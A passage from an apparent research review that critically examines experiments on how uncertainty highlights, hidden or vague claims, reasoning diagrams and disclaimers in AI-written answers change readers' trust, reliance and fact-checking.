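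The readers relied on an unmarked image about as much as their experience suggested, and then the software's performance changed, so they were not obviously careless. Something similar could happen to a person who has used a flagging method on well-known subjects and then asks about an obscure one. It could also happen after a model update, if the errors that remain are those that appear in every sample. Zhang and colleagues warn that text without a highlight can still be false, but this would not help much in these cases, because the reader needs to know how often such text is false on the subject in question.

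### Evidence from AI answers

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, studied a situation closer to that of a chatbot user. In their experiment, 4,927 people, representative of US adults, read answers from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results. The nine questions covered topics such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Some participants saw answers with highlights indicating the AI's confidence, either orange for uncertain passages only, or orange for uncertain passages and green for confident ones.

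Both versions lowered people's trust in the answer and their willingness to share it. The drop was larger with orange alone, which marked only the doubtful passages. The effect was significant for inflation, taxes, healthcare, vaccines and climate change, but not for gun control, immigration, police oversight or jobs lost to AI.

This doesn't rule out an implied truth effect on the unmarked text. Participants rated whether the whole response was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy, and Li and Aral did not measure trust in the unmarked passages separately. Participants may have trusted the orange passages so much less that the overall ratings fell even though they trusted the unmarked ones more, or the highlights may have made them doubt the unmarked passages too. The ratings also don't show whether the lower trust was justified, since participants did not have to separate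 true statements from false ones.

In Li and Aral's study, people who saw highlights clicked less and spent less time on the answers than people who saw the same answers without them. In the Accenture experiment, by contrast, full highlighting made people work for longer. The difference may come from the task, since the professionals had to produce a summary that someone might use, while Li and Aral's participants only had to give an opinion. This is somewhat concerning, because an ordinary reader may take a highlight as a reason to dismiss an answer without checking any of it.

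Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users of AI tools for *When Should I Trust This?* and asked what they thought a chatbot's confidence meant. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified the answer, and added, "So I wouldn't need to do that". This is one person's remark about an explicit label, but a user who believes that the system checks facts before it reports confidence could easily assume that an unflagged claim has also been verified, and so trust it too much.

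A direct test would show two groups of readers the same false claims. One group would see them in an answer without flags, and the other would see them unmarked in an answer that flags other claims. The test would record how confident readers are in each claim and whether they look it up. The Accenture experiment had much of this design, including planted errors and a control group, but it did not measure people's confidence in each claim.

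Gosline's later work avoids the contrast between marked and unmarked text. In a study with the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, her team asked people to explain why they were following an AI agent's recommendation before they acted on it. *5 things to consider when working with AI* (Brown, 2026) reports that this reduced uncritical reliance and improved accuracy without significantly changing the time people spent. Just asking people whether they were sure also reduced their reliance. Such questions apply to the whole recommendation, so they don't make any part of it look approved. But they also don't indicate where an error might be, which is a serious drawback in an answer with dozens of claims.

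## Marking every phrase, marking only doubtful ones, or hiding them: the IBM experiments

A designer can avoid the contrast between marked and unmarked text by colouring the whole answer according to its scores or by removing the doubtful parts. Researchers at IBM have tested both methods, relying mainly on people's ratings.

*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees. In the first, participants saw a question about Beyoncé's films, a one-sentence answer and a Wikipedia passage that the researchers told them to treat as accurate. The researchers had deliberately made about half of the answer false. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on this experiment, gives the wording. The answer described *Austin Powers in Goldmember*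 as a documentary, swapped the release years of two films and named Foxxy Cleopatra, the character Beyoncé plays, as a co-star.

Participants rated the plain answer first and then six marked versions of it. The marks showed a factuality score from 0 to 1 for each part of the answer. Full colouring gave every part a background colour on a scale from red (0) to green (1), while threshold colouring marked only the parts that scored below 0.5. A third style printed the score beside each part, with a coloured underline. Each style had two versions, one that scored whole phrases, so that one wrong word lowered the score of the whole phrase, and one that scored terms, usually single words or names.

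The second experiment repeated this with two new answers, one to a medical question and one to a human resources question. Each participant saw one of them. The table gives the average ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Version of the answer | Trust, first experiment | Trust, second | Ease of checking, first | Ease of checking, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 2.63 | 2.75 | 4.29 | 4.81 |
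| All phrases coloured | 3.31 | 3.67 | 4.74 | 5.03 |
| Low-scoring phrases coloured | 3.22 | 3.38 | 4.53 | 4.58 |
| Phrases with numbers | 3.21 | 3.55 | 4.38 | 4.51 |
| All terms coloured | 3.62 | 3.34 | 4.72 | 4.23 |
| Low-scoring terms coloured | 3.49 | 3.18 | 4.88 | 4.44 |
| Terms with numbers | 3.54 | 2.94 | 4.32 | 3.57 |

People trusted every marked version significantly more than plain text, except terms with numbers in the second experiment. Average trust stayed below the midpoint of 4, so people still leaned towards distrust, which is reasonable for an answer with so many errors.

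The results for ease of checking are less consistent. In the first experiment, people found answers significantly easier to check than plain text when all phrases, all terms or only low-scoring terms were coloured. In the second, no version was significantly easier to check than plain text, and two were significantly harder: all terms coloured and terms with numbers. Do and colleagues still conclude that colouring every phrase makes an answer easier to check. The second experiment supports this only weakly, as the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

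They suggest that clutter explains the change. The Beyoncé answer had 10 marked terms, the medical answer had 17, and the human resources answer had 39. If clutter is the cause, marking every term would probably work even worse in an ordinary chatbot answer, which is often longer still.

### Full or threshold colouring

In the second experiment, people ranked all seven versions from most to least preferred, and full colouring by phrase came first with an average rank of 2.56. Its lead over every other version was statistically significant. Phrases with numbers came next at 3.56, followed by low-scoring phrases at 3.62. Plain text averaged 5.14, about the same as terms with numbers. In the first experiment, people preferred every marked version to plain text but had no clear favourite among them.

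This preference is the main argument for full colouring over threshold colouring. When the two were applied to the same unit of text, they never differed significantly in trust or ease of checking, but averaged over phrases and terms, full colouring got slightly more trust in the second experiment (3.50 against 3.28). In the Microsoft experiment, which measured decisions, adding green to red made little difference to how many people chose the right car.

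Full colouring may also show a false claim in green, rather than leaving it plain, when the flagging method misses it. The green looks like the kind of approval that Zhang and colleagues advise designers to avoid.

Readers may also be less forgiving of a false claim marked in green. In interviews by Warren and colleagues, people found low confidence in a correct answer confusing but acceptable, while high confidence in a wrong answer badly damaged their trust. The IBM experiments can't show how readers would react to wrong marks, because the researchers designed the marks to be reliable.

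### Whether the extra trust is justified

Do and colleagues interpret the change in trust as calibration, meaning that people's trust moved closer to what the system deserved. Their main evidence is that the direction of the change depended on people's first impressions. In the first experiment, once the marks appeared, trust rose among the 87 people who had rated the plain answer's accuracy at 4 or lower and fell among the 17 who had rated it higher. The same happened in the second experiment, with groups of 91 and 13. On this reading, people who had spotted the errors gave the system credit for finding them too, and people who had missed them became more cautious.

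The fall in trust among people who had missed the errors looks like calibration, but it comes from 30 people across both experiments. Part of it may also be regression to the mean, in which people who give an unusually high rating the first time tend to give a lower one the second time, even if nothing has changed. The 2024 report adds a significance test, but it shows only that people who thought the plain answer more accurate also gave higher trust ratings later. It doesn't test whether trust moved in opposite directions in the two groups.

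The rise in trust among everyone else is harder to call calibration. Most participants already thought the answer was inaccurate, and it was still half false after the marks appeared, so they had no new reason to trust the model that wrote it. But the question asked about trust in "the AI system that generated the response", which a participant could easily take to include the tool that had just found the errors.

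Trusting that tool was reasonable in the experiments because the researchers based its scores on answers they knew to be correct. In the first experiment, they assigned the scores by hand. In the second, they took correct answers from a language model, edited errors into them and scored each part by its similarity to the original wording. A real flagging method has no correct version to compare with, so the same trust could be misplaced.

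Another result in the 2024 report suggests that trust can rise even when a design doesn't point out errors. After the factuality scores, Do and colleagues showed participants answers linked to their source by either reference numbers or highlighting of the relevant parts of the source. Trust was 3.40 and 3.23 respectively, compared with 2.63 for plain text, which is about the same rise as factuality marks produced. Yet participants found the answer significantly harder to check with either kind of link (3.81 for both, against 4.29). Some of the extra trust may have carried over from the earlier designs, but the result is hard to explain as calibration.

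Li and Aral found something similar in AI search results, where references raised trust by about the same amount whether the links were valid or broken. People may treat visible signs of care as evidence of reliability. One interviewee in the study by Warren and colleagues took a low-confidence label as a sign that the system's makers were at least trying to be open.

In the same experiment by Li and Aral, however, uncertainty highlights lowered trust, perhaps because participants rated the response with no source passage beside it. An orange highlight could be their first sign of a problem, as it was for the few IBM participants who had thought the answer accurate. Most of the other IBM participants had already found errors, so the marks confirmed what they knew.

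Neither IBM experiment measured how many errors people found, and we couldn't infer that number even from well-calibrated trust. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an earlier study in which confidence scores calibrated people's trust but didn't improve their decisions, because people couldn't tell right outputs from wrong ones when the scores were similar.

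### Removing doubtful claims or making them vague

Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, tested whether readers are better off not seeing doubtful claims at all. Their 148 participants, also IBM employees, imagined they were journalists and read four ChatGPT-written biographies of little-known people. The biographies contained an average of 34 small claims each, and human annotators judged 43% of them false.

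One group saw the plain text. Another saw the false parts in orange, and a third saw the true parts in blue. For a fourth group, the researchers replaced the false parts with "[..]". The last group read a version in which a language model had replaced false details with vaguer ones, and the researchers had corrected the result by hand. For example, "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s".

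After each biography, participants judged whether one statement from the original text was correct. They could open a link to the person's Wikipedia page. At the end, they rated the AI's trustworthiness and how well they understood when its answers might be wrong.

| Version of the biography | Trust (1–5) | Statements judged correctly | Wikipedia link opened | Understood when the AI might be wrong (1–5) |
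|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.22 | 78% | 58% | 3.26 |
| False parts in orange | 3.23 | 66% | 37% | 3.69 |
| True parts in blue | 3.31 | 78% | 60% | 3.37 |
| False parts removed | 3.87 | 86% | 59% | 3.12 |
| False parts made vague | 3.87 | 90% | 56% | 2.97 |

Both ways of hiding false content raised trust significantly above the other three versions. Marking the false parts had no effect on trust, although it had raised trust in the earlier experiments. The trust questions, texts and design all differed between the experiments. Each person in this experiment saw only one version, whereas everyone in the earlier ones saw plain text first and then a series of improvements to it, which may have encouraged them to rate each marked version higher.

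People who saw the false parts in orange judged only 66% of statements correctly, although every mark was right by the researchers' labels. Someone who rejected every orange statement and accepted the rest would have scored 100%, so many participants must have ignored the marks, misunderstood them or lost track of them. The group that saw the marks also opened the Wikipedia link less often than the other groups. Neither difference from plain text was statistically significant, so the marks may not have done any harm, but there is no sign that they helped.

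People who read the versions without false content did significantly better than people who saw orange marks, but not significantly better than people who read plain text. Do and Geyer take this as evidence that hiding calibrates trust better than highlighting does, but the groups faced different tasks. People with orange marks had to reject a false statement they had just read. People in the hidden-content groups had never seen it, so they could do well by accepting whatever was in the biography and rejecting whatever was missing. Their higher scores show that they benefited from reading a more accurate text, but not that they had become better at judging claims.

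### What a reader loses

Do and Geyer advise designers to hide doubtful content instead of highlighting it. Whether this is wise depends heavily on the quality of the scores. In the invented 20-claim answer, removing the flagged claims would delete three false claims and two true ones, and with a more accurate model, most of the deleted claims would be true. A flag on a true claim leads the reader to check it unnecessarily, but if the interface deletes the claim, the reader may never know it was there.

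The participants were unlikely to notice such losses because they knew almost nothing about the people in the biographies, with an average familiarity of 1.05 out of 5. They rated the version with removed text slightly less complete than plain text (3.07 against 3.45), but the groups did not differ significantly. A reader who knew the subject, or needed a particular detail, might be much less satisfied.

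Vague wording keeps the text readable but can leave the reader with nothing useful to check. Someone who needs to know where a sculptor moved in 1950 could look up "Paris" to see whether it is right, but "another country" gives them nothing specific to look up. The vague version would still be false if the sculptor never moved abroad. Do and Geyer say that the right amount of vagueness depends on how wrong the original is, and that medical uses may allow little or none.

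Hiding errors also makes it harder to judge how reliable the whole answer is. A page full of orange warns readers that the model is unreliable on the subject. A row of "[..]" marks gives a weaker warning, and smooth, vague prose gives almost none. The ratings of how well people understood when the AI might be wrong fit this pattern. The average was highest for orange marks and lowest for vague wording, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

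The higher trust is therefore justified for the edited text, which contained no known errors, but less so for the model, which got 43% of the facts wrong. People who came away trusting the model could be misled when they used it without the same editing. As a compromise, Do and Geyer suggest letting readers hover over the text to reveal what is hidden. Readers could then recover true claims, but only if they thought to look.

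### When marks on true facts make wrong answers convincing

The blue marks on true text had little effect in that experiment, but marks on supporting facts had a much larger effect in *HoT*. The title stands for Highlighted Chain of Thought, a way of prompting a model to show which facts from the question it uses in its step-by-step reasoning. The model first repeats the question with tags around the key facts, then tags the same facts where they appear in its answer. The interface turns the tags into coloured highlights that show readers where a fact came from, so they are closer to citations than to uncertainty flags.

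In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) asked 63 students to judge whether a model's answers were right. Each student saw 10 answers to arithmetic problems or questions about a short passage, and had up to two minutes for each. The answers came from a pool in which half were wrong. One group saw the answers with highlights, and the other saw the same text without them.

| | No highlights | Highlights |
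|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 72.2% | 54.8% |
| Average seconds per answer | 62.4 | 47.3 |

People who saw highlights were about a quarter faster and accepted more right answers, but they accepted 45% of the wrong ones, compared with 28% for people without highlights. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, their accuracy would be about 70%, compared with 76% without highlights.

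A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that the loss on wrong answers is unlikely to be chance, but the gain on right ones could be. The time limit makes that gain even less certain, because the researchers recorded an answer as rejected when someone ran out of time. People without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often, which would lower their score on right answers and raise it on wrong ones. This could explain the whole gain from highlights on right answers, but only about 3 of the 17 percentage points lost on wrong ones, unless people ran out of time mostly on wrong answers.

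Two of the mistakes that people accepted show how highlights can mislead. In one problem, the model highlighted the correct figures but multiplied 17 by 241 to get 4,100 instead of 4,097. In another, it had to count a kicker's field goals in the last quarter of an American football game. It highlighted two, missed a third later in the passage and answered "two". A reader who checked only the highlights would have found nothing wrong in either answer.

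Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights still help overall because models are usually right. They combine the two accuracy figures according to how often the model is right:

> accuracy of readers = (share of answers that are right) × (share of right answers accepted) + (share that are wrong) × (share of wrong answers rejected)

For a model that is right 90% of the time, this gives 81.5% with highlights and 78.2% without. But a reader who accepted every answer would be correct 90% of the time. By this formula, readers with highlights do better than readers without them only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time, and better than readers who accept everything only if it is right less than about 78% of the time. The main reason to check a more accurate model's answers is to catch its rare errors, and the highlights did the most harm at that task.

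The same prompting also raised models' accuracy across the arithmetic tests by an average of 2.6 percentage points, which could offset part of the harm. Suppose it raised a model's accuracy from 90% to 92.6%, and readers accepted wrong answers at the rates in the study. Out of every 100 answers, they would accept about 3.3 wrong ones with highlights, compared with 2.8 from the less accurate model without highlights.

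## Marking words, reasoning steps or the whole answer: two experiments

The IBM researchers compared marks on single terms with marks on phrases mainly by asking people to rate them. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) measured behavior. They showed people a model's uncertainty for individual words, for reasoning steps or for the whole answer, and recorded whether people agreed with the model and whether they checked its answer elsewhere. Kim (2024) notes that in earlier research on AI decision aids, showing uncertainty made people more vigilant and improved their performance. Most of those aids gave one prediction with one score, so the research provides little evidence about answers with many scores.

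The 192 participants lived in the United States and had used language models before. Nearly all had a degree, and none worked in medicine. Each answered eight hard yes-or-no questions about medicine with the help of one- or two-paragraph answers that GPT-4o-mini had written in advance. Four of the eight answers were wrong. The four groups of 48 saw the same wording, and only the display of uncertainty differed. Participants could open the sources listed under an answer or use a Google search panel beside it.

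The wrong answers were fluent, but at least one listed a source whose title hinted at the error. The model answered incorrectly that the US drug regulator had approved spironolactone for acne. One of the sources below the answer was titled "Off-label use of spironolactone in acne", and off-label use means prescribing a drug for a purpose that the regulator has not approved.

### How the researchers produced and displayed the scores

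The word scores came from token probabilities, the same signal as in the Microsoft experiment. When a word consisted of several tokens, the researchers averaged the logarithms of their probabilities:

> uncertainty of a word = 1 − exp(average log probability of its tokens)

Suppose a word splits into three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The average of their logarithms is −0.34, and exp(−0.34) is 0.71, so the word's uncertainty is 29%. The interface gave uncertain words a red background, darker for higher uncertainty. Readers could hover over a word to see its uncertainty, and move a slider to choose how uncertain a word had to be to be highlighted.

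For the step scores, the model divided its answer into a central claim and a list of arguments for or against it. It then gave each one an uncertainty score from 0% to 100%, and the researchers adjusted these scores with a published method. Readers saw an interactive diagram with lines connecting the central claim to the arguments, each with its own score.

The whole-answer score was the simplest. The model generated one number for its uncertainty about the entire answer, and a red bar below the text showed that number.

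### What the marks changed

In the table, an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group without marks.

| | No marks | Words | Steps | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 67.4% | 73.0%* | 66.9% | 65.7% |
| Agreed when it was right | 82.7% | 88.6% | 82.0% | 76.6% |
| Agreed when it was wrong | 51.7% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 55.1% |
| Final answers that were correct | 65.7% | 64.8% | 64.6% | 61.7% |
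| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.16 | 3.96* | 4.09* |
| Confidence in the model's answer (1–5) | 3.58 | 3.62 | 3.44 | 3.50 |

Marking words raised people's agreement with the model by about six percentage points, whether the model was right or wrong. Under-reliance therefore fell about as much as over-reliance rose, and accuracy stayed the same. Marking reasoning steps or the whole answer left agreement roughly unchanged but made people less sure of their own answers.

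Step marks also led people to check answers less often. They clicked on a source for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without marks, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Word marks and whole-answer marks did not significantly change either rate. None of the marks significantly changed how long people took or how well they felt they understood when the model might be wrong.

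The effect of word marks on agreement is small and uncertain. Readers who saw them agreed with the model on about half a question more out of eight, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (68% to 78% with word marks, 63% to 72% without). Villavicencio and colleagues measured ten outcomes on each question and compared three kinds of marks with none. Of those 30 comparisons, one or two would probably reach significance by chance even if marks had no effect, and the analysis plan mentions no correction for this. The drop in link clicks with step marks is much larger, and searches also fell, so chance is a less likely explanation for that effect.

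Several of the published numbers conflict. The text gives 51.7% for agreement with wrong answers in the group without marks, while a table gives 47.2%. The text reports that people with step marks clicked on links for 11.8% of right answers and 20.4% of wrong ones. With equal numbers of each, the overall rate should be about 16%, about half the 31.8% reported elsewhere. One interval for a click rate extends to 103.3%, which is impossible for a share of questions, so some of these figures may be average numbers of clicks. The direction of the effect on link clicks is probably right, but its size is in doubt. The figures for web searches are consistent with one another.

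### Efficient checking or misplaced trust

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram of steps instead of checking outside the answer. This saved effort with no downside if the scores helped people see which answers needed a search. But if the diagram merely looked thorough, people stopped checking answers that they should have checked.

The search figures fit the first reading better. People who saw step marks ran a search for 33.9% of the wrong answers and only 15.7% of the right ones. People without marks did so for 34.2% of answers on average, and whether the model was correct made no significant difference. So most of the reduction seems to have come from fewer searches about right answers. People with step marks also accepted no more wrong answers than people without marks.

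Participants' written comments afterwards were less reassuring. Twelve people with step marks explained why they had not verified answers, compared with five who had whole-answer marks and four who had word marks. Some of them simply trusted the AI, and one saw no need to check because the tool had summarised "all key information". People with step marks also reported basing their final answer on the model's for 74.3% of questions, compared with 67.5% without marks.

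If the diagram had falsely reassured people, though, they should have become more confident, but they became less sure of their own answers. The researchers argue from an exploratory analysis that step marks raised confidence in the model from 3.24 to 3.52. This argument is weak because, in their main analysis, confidence in the model was slightly lower with step marks than without (3.44 against 3.58).

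Another possibility is that searching helped so little here that doing less of it did no harm. The researchers chose questions that search engines could not readily answer, and people who saw no marks still accepted half of the wrong answers. One participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got four of the eight questions right. If a quick search could answer the questions, the same drop in searching could lead people to accept many more wrong answers.

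### Whether granularity explains the differences

The three displays differed in more than the size of the unit marked. Word scores measured how predictable each word was, while step and whole-answer scores were the model's own estimates of its uncertainty. Word scores appeared as coloured text, step scores as a diagram and whole-answer scores as a bar. An effect of step marks could therefore come from the size of the unit, the source of the score or the diagram.

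Even without uncertainty scores, the diagram could help readers a great deal. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked 125 students to judge step-by-step solutions to school maths problems. Students who saw the steps as an interactive diagram with no uncertainty scores judged 85.6% correctly, compared with 73.5% for those who saw plain text. Nine in ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected them all would have scored 90%. But students with the diagram were also better at identifying the faulty step (85.2% against 66.1%), which a greater tendency to reject solutions can't explain. The diagram came with a summary of the problem and colours that linked each quantity to its place in the solution, so the layout may not account for all of the improvement.

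A fifth group in the medical experiment, with the diagram but no numbers, would have shown how much of the drop in searching came from the uncertainty scores. Villavicencio and colleagues defend their design by arguing that each level of detail needs its own scoring method and display, and that using one approach for all three would be unrealistic. The design is a reasonable way to compare products a company might build, but it doesn't justify attributing the differences to the level of detail. To isolate that effect, a study could score every claim by one method, then use the same scores and colours to mark either the claims or the whole answer.

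The three researchers kept the scores roughly consistent across the displays by reviewing them side by side and discussing any question where the level of uncertainty seemed to differ substantially. This makes it less likely that one group saw more alarming scores, but a person's impression of a page of red words is hard to equate with a number on a bar.

### Were the scores too confident?

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that accuracy didn't improve because the questions were difficult and language models tend to be overconfident. The whole-answer scores they showed don't fit the overconfidence explanation well. The model's stated uncertainty was 87%, 75%, 55% and 42% on the four wrong answers, and 52%, 21% and 7% on three of the right ones.

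On a yes-or-no question, an uncertainty of 87% should mean that the opposite answer is probably right. A reader who rejected every answer with a score above 50% would have judged five of these seven answers (71%) correctly. The people who saw these scores were correct 61.7% of the time across all eight questions and agreed with more than half of the wrong answers. Seven answers are far too few to show that the model's estimates are good in general, but on these questions the bar contained useful information that many people did not use.

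Participants may not have known how to use the certainty scores. One didn't understand how the system determined its certainty, and others noticed that the scores did not always match the quality of the answers. Another said that a score of about 50% made them "really dig" to check the response. That was sensible, but there was even more reason to doubt a score of 87%. A short explanation with an example might have helped more than a finer-grained display.

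The word scores are harder to assess, because a word may be red only because the model could have phrased the point differently. Some participants found the scores a useful guide to what needed checking, while others called them "visual noise". One wanted to double-check answers with many red words, which suggests that some people judged the whole answer by the amount of red. An answer with little red could then seem safe, which might explain why word marks raised agreement. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, highlights also made people accept more wrong answers, though those highlights did not mark uncertainty.

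The medical experiment can't test this explanation because participants gave only one verdict on each answer. Those verdicts don't show which false claims participants noticed or how much they trusted the words not marked in red.

### Highlights, a disclaimer or an unstated answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found that word marks had the opposite effect, making people rely on the model less. Their 400 participants each answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated how many items were in two photographed jars, one holding 403 chickpeas and the other 856 jellybeans. For each problem, people answered alone, then saw good or bad advice from GPT-4o and answered again.

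One group saw the advice unchanged. A second saw uncertain words highlighted, in red if a token's probability was below about 37% and in pink if it was between 37% and 61%. A third saw a standing disclaimer reminding them to verify the information. The last group got an implicit answer, which gave the reasoning but left out the conclusion. For the jars, these readers had to do the final calculation themselves.

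Bo and colleagues looked only at cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. This shows whether the advice changed someone's mind, which a simple agreement rate can't. On the logic questions, following the advice meant switching to the model's answer. On the jars, the researchers measured how far people moved towards the model's number:

> weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

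Someone who first guesses 300, sees advice of 500 and settles on 400 has a weight of 0.5. In the table, a weight above 0.5 counts as following the advice. For the jars, good advice is a number that would have improved the person's first guess. An asterisk marks a significant difference from plain advice.

| | Logic: bad advice followed (over-reliance) | Logic: good advice not followed (under-reliance) | Jars: bad advice followed | Jars: good advice not followed |
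|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 56% | 34% | 61% | 20% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38%* | 48% | 58% | 20% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 53% | 26% |
| Implicit answer | 37%* | 42% | 45%* | 55% |

On the logic questions, highlights reduced over-reliance by 18 percentage points, but under-reliance rose by 14. The rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.1), so its true size is uncertain. If it is real, the highlights mostly made people more reluctant to follow any advice.

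Whether these highlights help depends on how often the advice is right when the person and the model disagree. If it is right in half of those cases, people would correctly decide whether to follow it 57% of the time with highlights and 55% without. If it is right in 90% of them, the figures would be 53% with highlights and 64% without. The highlights make decisions worse once the advice is right in more than about 56% of disagreements, so with a reasonably good model they would probably do more harm than good.

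Even the reduction in over-reliance did not lead to better answers. On the logic questions, only 36% of first answers were correct, so people who resisted bad advice often kept their own wrong answers. After the advice, 46.1% of answers were correct across all groups, and none of the alternatives differed significantly from plain advice.

On the jars, highlights barely changed how many people moved at least halfway towards the advice, but fewer people adopted it completely. The share who fully adopted good advice fell significantly, from 47% to 30%. For bad advice, the share fell from 32% to 23%, which was borderline significant (p = 0.05). People seem to have hedged by choosing a number slightly short of the model's.

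The implicit answer reduced over-reliance on both tasks, but on the jar task it increased under-reliance, and participants left more than half of the good advice unused. The paper's p-value of 0.17 for this increase looks like a misprint, because a smaller increase, measured with a stricter definition of ignoring the advice, has a p-value below 0.001. Many participants may have preferred their first guess to doing the calculation.

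The disclaimer did best on the logic questions. Over-reliance and under-reliance both fell, and the ratio of good advice followed to bad advice followed improved significantly (p = 0.04). This is surprising because the disclaimer was the same whether the advice was good or bad. It could only have worked by making people think harder, yet they spent little more time on the advice than people who saw no disclaimer. The effect did not appear on the jars and rests on two logic questions, so it may well be chance. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a permanent notice, and the experiment, with a median length of under ten minutes, was too short to test this.

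People who saw the highlights also took longer over the advice and rated it as less accurate and less helpful than people who saw it plain. On the logic questions, the highlight group's confidence rose more after wrong decisions about whether to rely on the model than after right ones (p = 0.03). The disclaimer group's confidence was better calibrated in one respect, because it rose less when they followed bad advice on a logic question than when they followed good advice.

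### Why word marks had opposite effects

Word marks increased agreement with the model in the medical experiment but reduced reliance on it in Bo and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that Bo and colleagues' participants already had an answer before they saw the advice, so a red word gave them a reason to keep it. The medical participants had no first answer, and the questions were too specialised for most of them to have an opinion. Bo and colleagues also explained the colours on every page and set the cut-offs themselves, while the medical participants could move a slider until much of the red disappeared.

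In both experiments, however, word marks did little to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The medical participants agreed with right answers 31 percentage points more often than with wrong ones, with or without word marks. On the logic questions, people followed good advice more often than bad advice, by 14 points with highlights and 10 points without them.

One would expect this if the red words had little to do with the errors. Neither study reports how often the two coincided, but we have good reason to doubt that they did in the second study. Bo and colleagues prepared advice for wrong options as well as right ones, and a model can defend a wrong option in fluent, high-probability words. Marks of the same kind did help in the Microsoft experiment, where they fell on the wrong numbers. This suggests that marking the actual errors matters more than how much text each mark covers.

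## Ranking the doubtful claims: the U-Lens study

Even flags on the right claims help only if the reader has time to check them. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found that one AI-written research report can contain hundreds of claims, that a single hard claim can take hours to check, and that people's attention fades over long sessions. They therefore chose 40 important or risky claims from each report and paid doctoral students to check them. On hidden test claims within their own specialties, the students were right only 60.8% of the time. Four in five of those test claims were unsupported, so a student who rejected them all would have been right about 80% of the time.

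Readers without that training get through few claims too. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues, 2026), 22 people checked a news-style article about films against the data behind it and reached about six verdicts each in 24 minutes. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they check AI output at least sometimes, and 11% said they do so when it looks suspicious. Kelley and colleagues point out that checking only what looks suspicious fails when the errors are hard to spot.

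Checking a few claims at random doesn't help much either. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate what a reader learns from checking b claims out of n and finding nothing wrong. If f of the claims are false, then

> chance of missing every error = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims from n. With 5 checks, 40 claims and 2 errors, the chance is 76%. A reader who starts out thinking it equally likely that the answer has no errors or two should be only 57% confident in it after five clean checks. To reach 80%, the reader would have to check 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80. A good ranking would improve these odds, because checks aimed at the likeliest errors are less likely to miss them all.

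Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built and tested U-Lens, a system that ranks the doubtful parts of an answer, explains each doubt and suggests what to do about it.

### Which parts of an answer people doubt

Before building the system, the researchers watched 12 daily users of language models (average age 23) as they each read three answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The answers were a biography, an account of a historical event and a scientific explanation, all on topics that people tend to recognise without knowing the details. Participants highlighted whatever they doubted, explained why, and said what they would do next.

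Participants' doubts ranged from a single date to a whole passage on an unfamiliar subject. Some concerned the relation between two statements. One participant noticed that a text described an object as observed in 1054 but first detected in 1968. A sample answer from the study has an easily missed error of this kind in a single sentence. It gives the Kepler space telescope a field of view of about 100 square degrees, which is roughly right, but equates this with a quarter of the visible sky. The field actually covers about a quarter of one per cent of the whole sky.

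Exact names, dates and numbers often made people suspicious, partly because people expected language models to invent them. These details are also quick to look up, which affected what people did about them.

| What people doubted | What they usually did or proposed |
|---|---|
| An exact name, date, number or place | Search the web |
| Vague wording, an unfamiliar term or missing background | Ask the same model to explain |
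| A whole passage | Ask for a new version or a summary, compare another model's answer, or drop the passage |
| A minor point, or one that was costly to check | Let the doubt stand |

Asking the same model again can clarify a term, but it does not verify a fact. Mei and colleagues do not report how many of the highlighted passages were false, so the study doesn't show whether participants were right to suspect exact details. Participants sometimes found it hard to say whether they doubted a passage. They wanted the system to show the most doubtful parts first and hide the details until they asked for them.

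### From token probabilities to a priority score

U-Lens uses grammatical rules and a language model to pick out "targets", the parts of an answer that might need checking. A target can be a word or phrase, a sentence, a passage, or a relation between pieces of text. U-Lens scores targets from signals the model produces while writing a single answer, whereas earlier prototypes such as RELIC showed readers how much sampled answers agree.

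To turn the signals into a score, the researchers trained a logistic model, a standard formula for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. They extracted 7,059 targets from 150 answers by Qwen3-8B: 4,698 words and phrases, 1,975 sentences and 386 passages. GPT-5.4, with access to web search, labelled each target as supported or unsupported. The researchers used 120 answers for training and kept 30 for testing. From 19 candidate signals they selected six, including the highest uncertainty of any token in the target, how the target's tokens rank for uncertainty, and the target's length. The model combines them as follows:

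> z = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₆x₆ + γ
>
> probability that the target is supported = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
>
> priority score = 1 − that probability

Here, x₁ to x₆ are the signals on a common scale, the β values are weights learned in training, and γ depends on whether the target is a phrase, a sentence or a passage. If z is −1.2, the probability of support is 0.23 and the priority score is 0.77.

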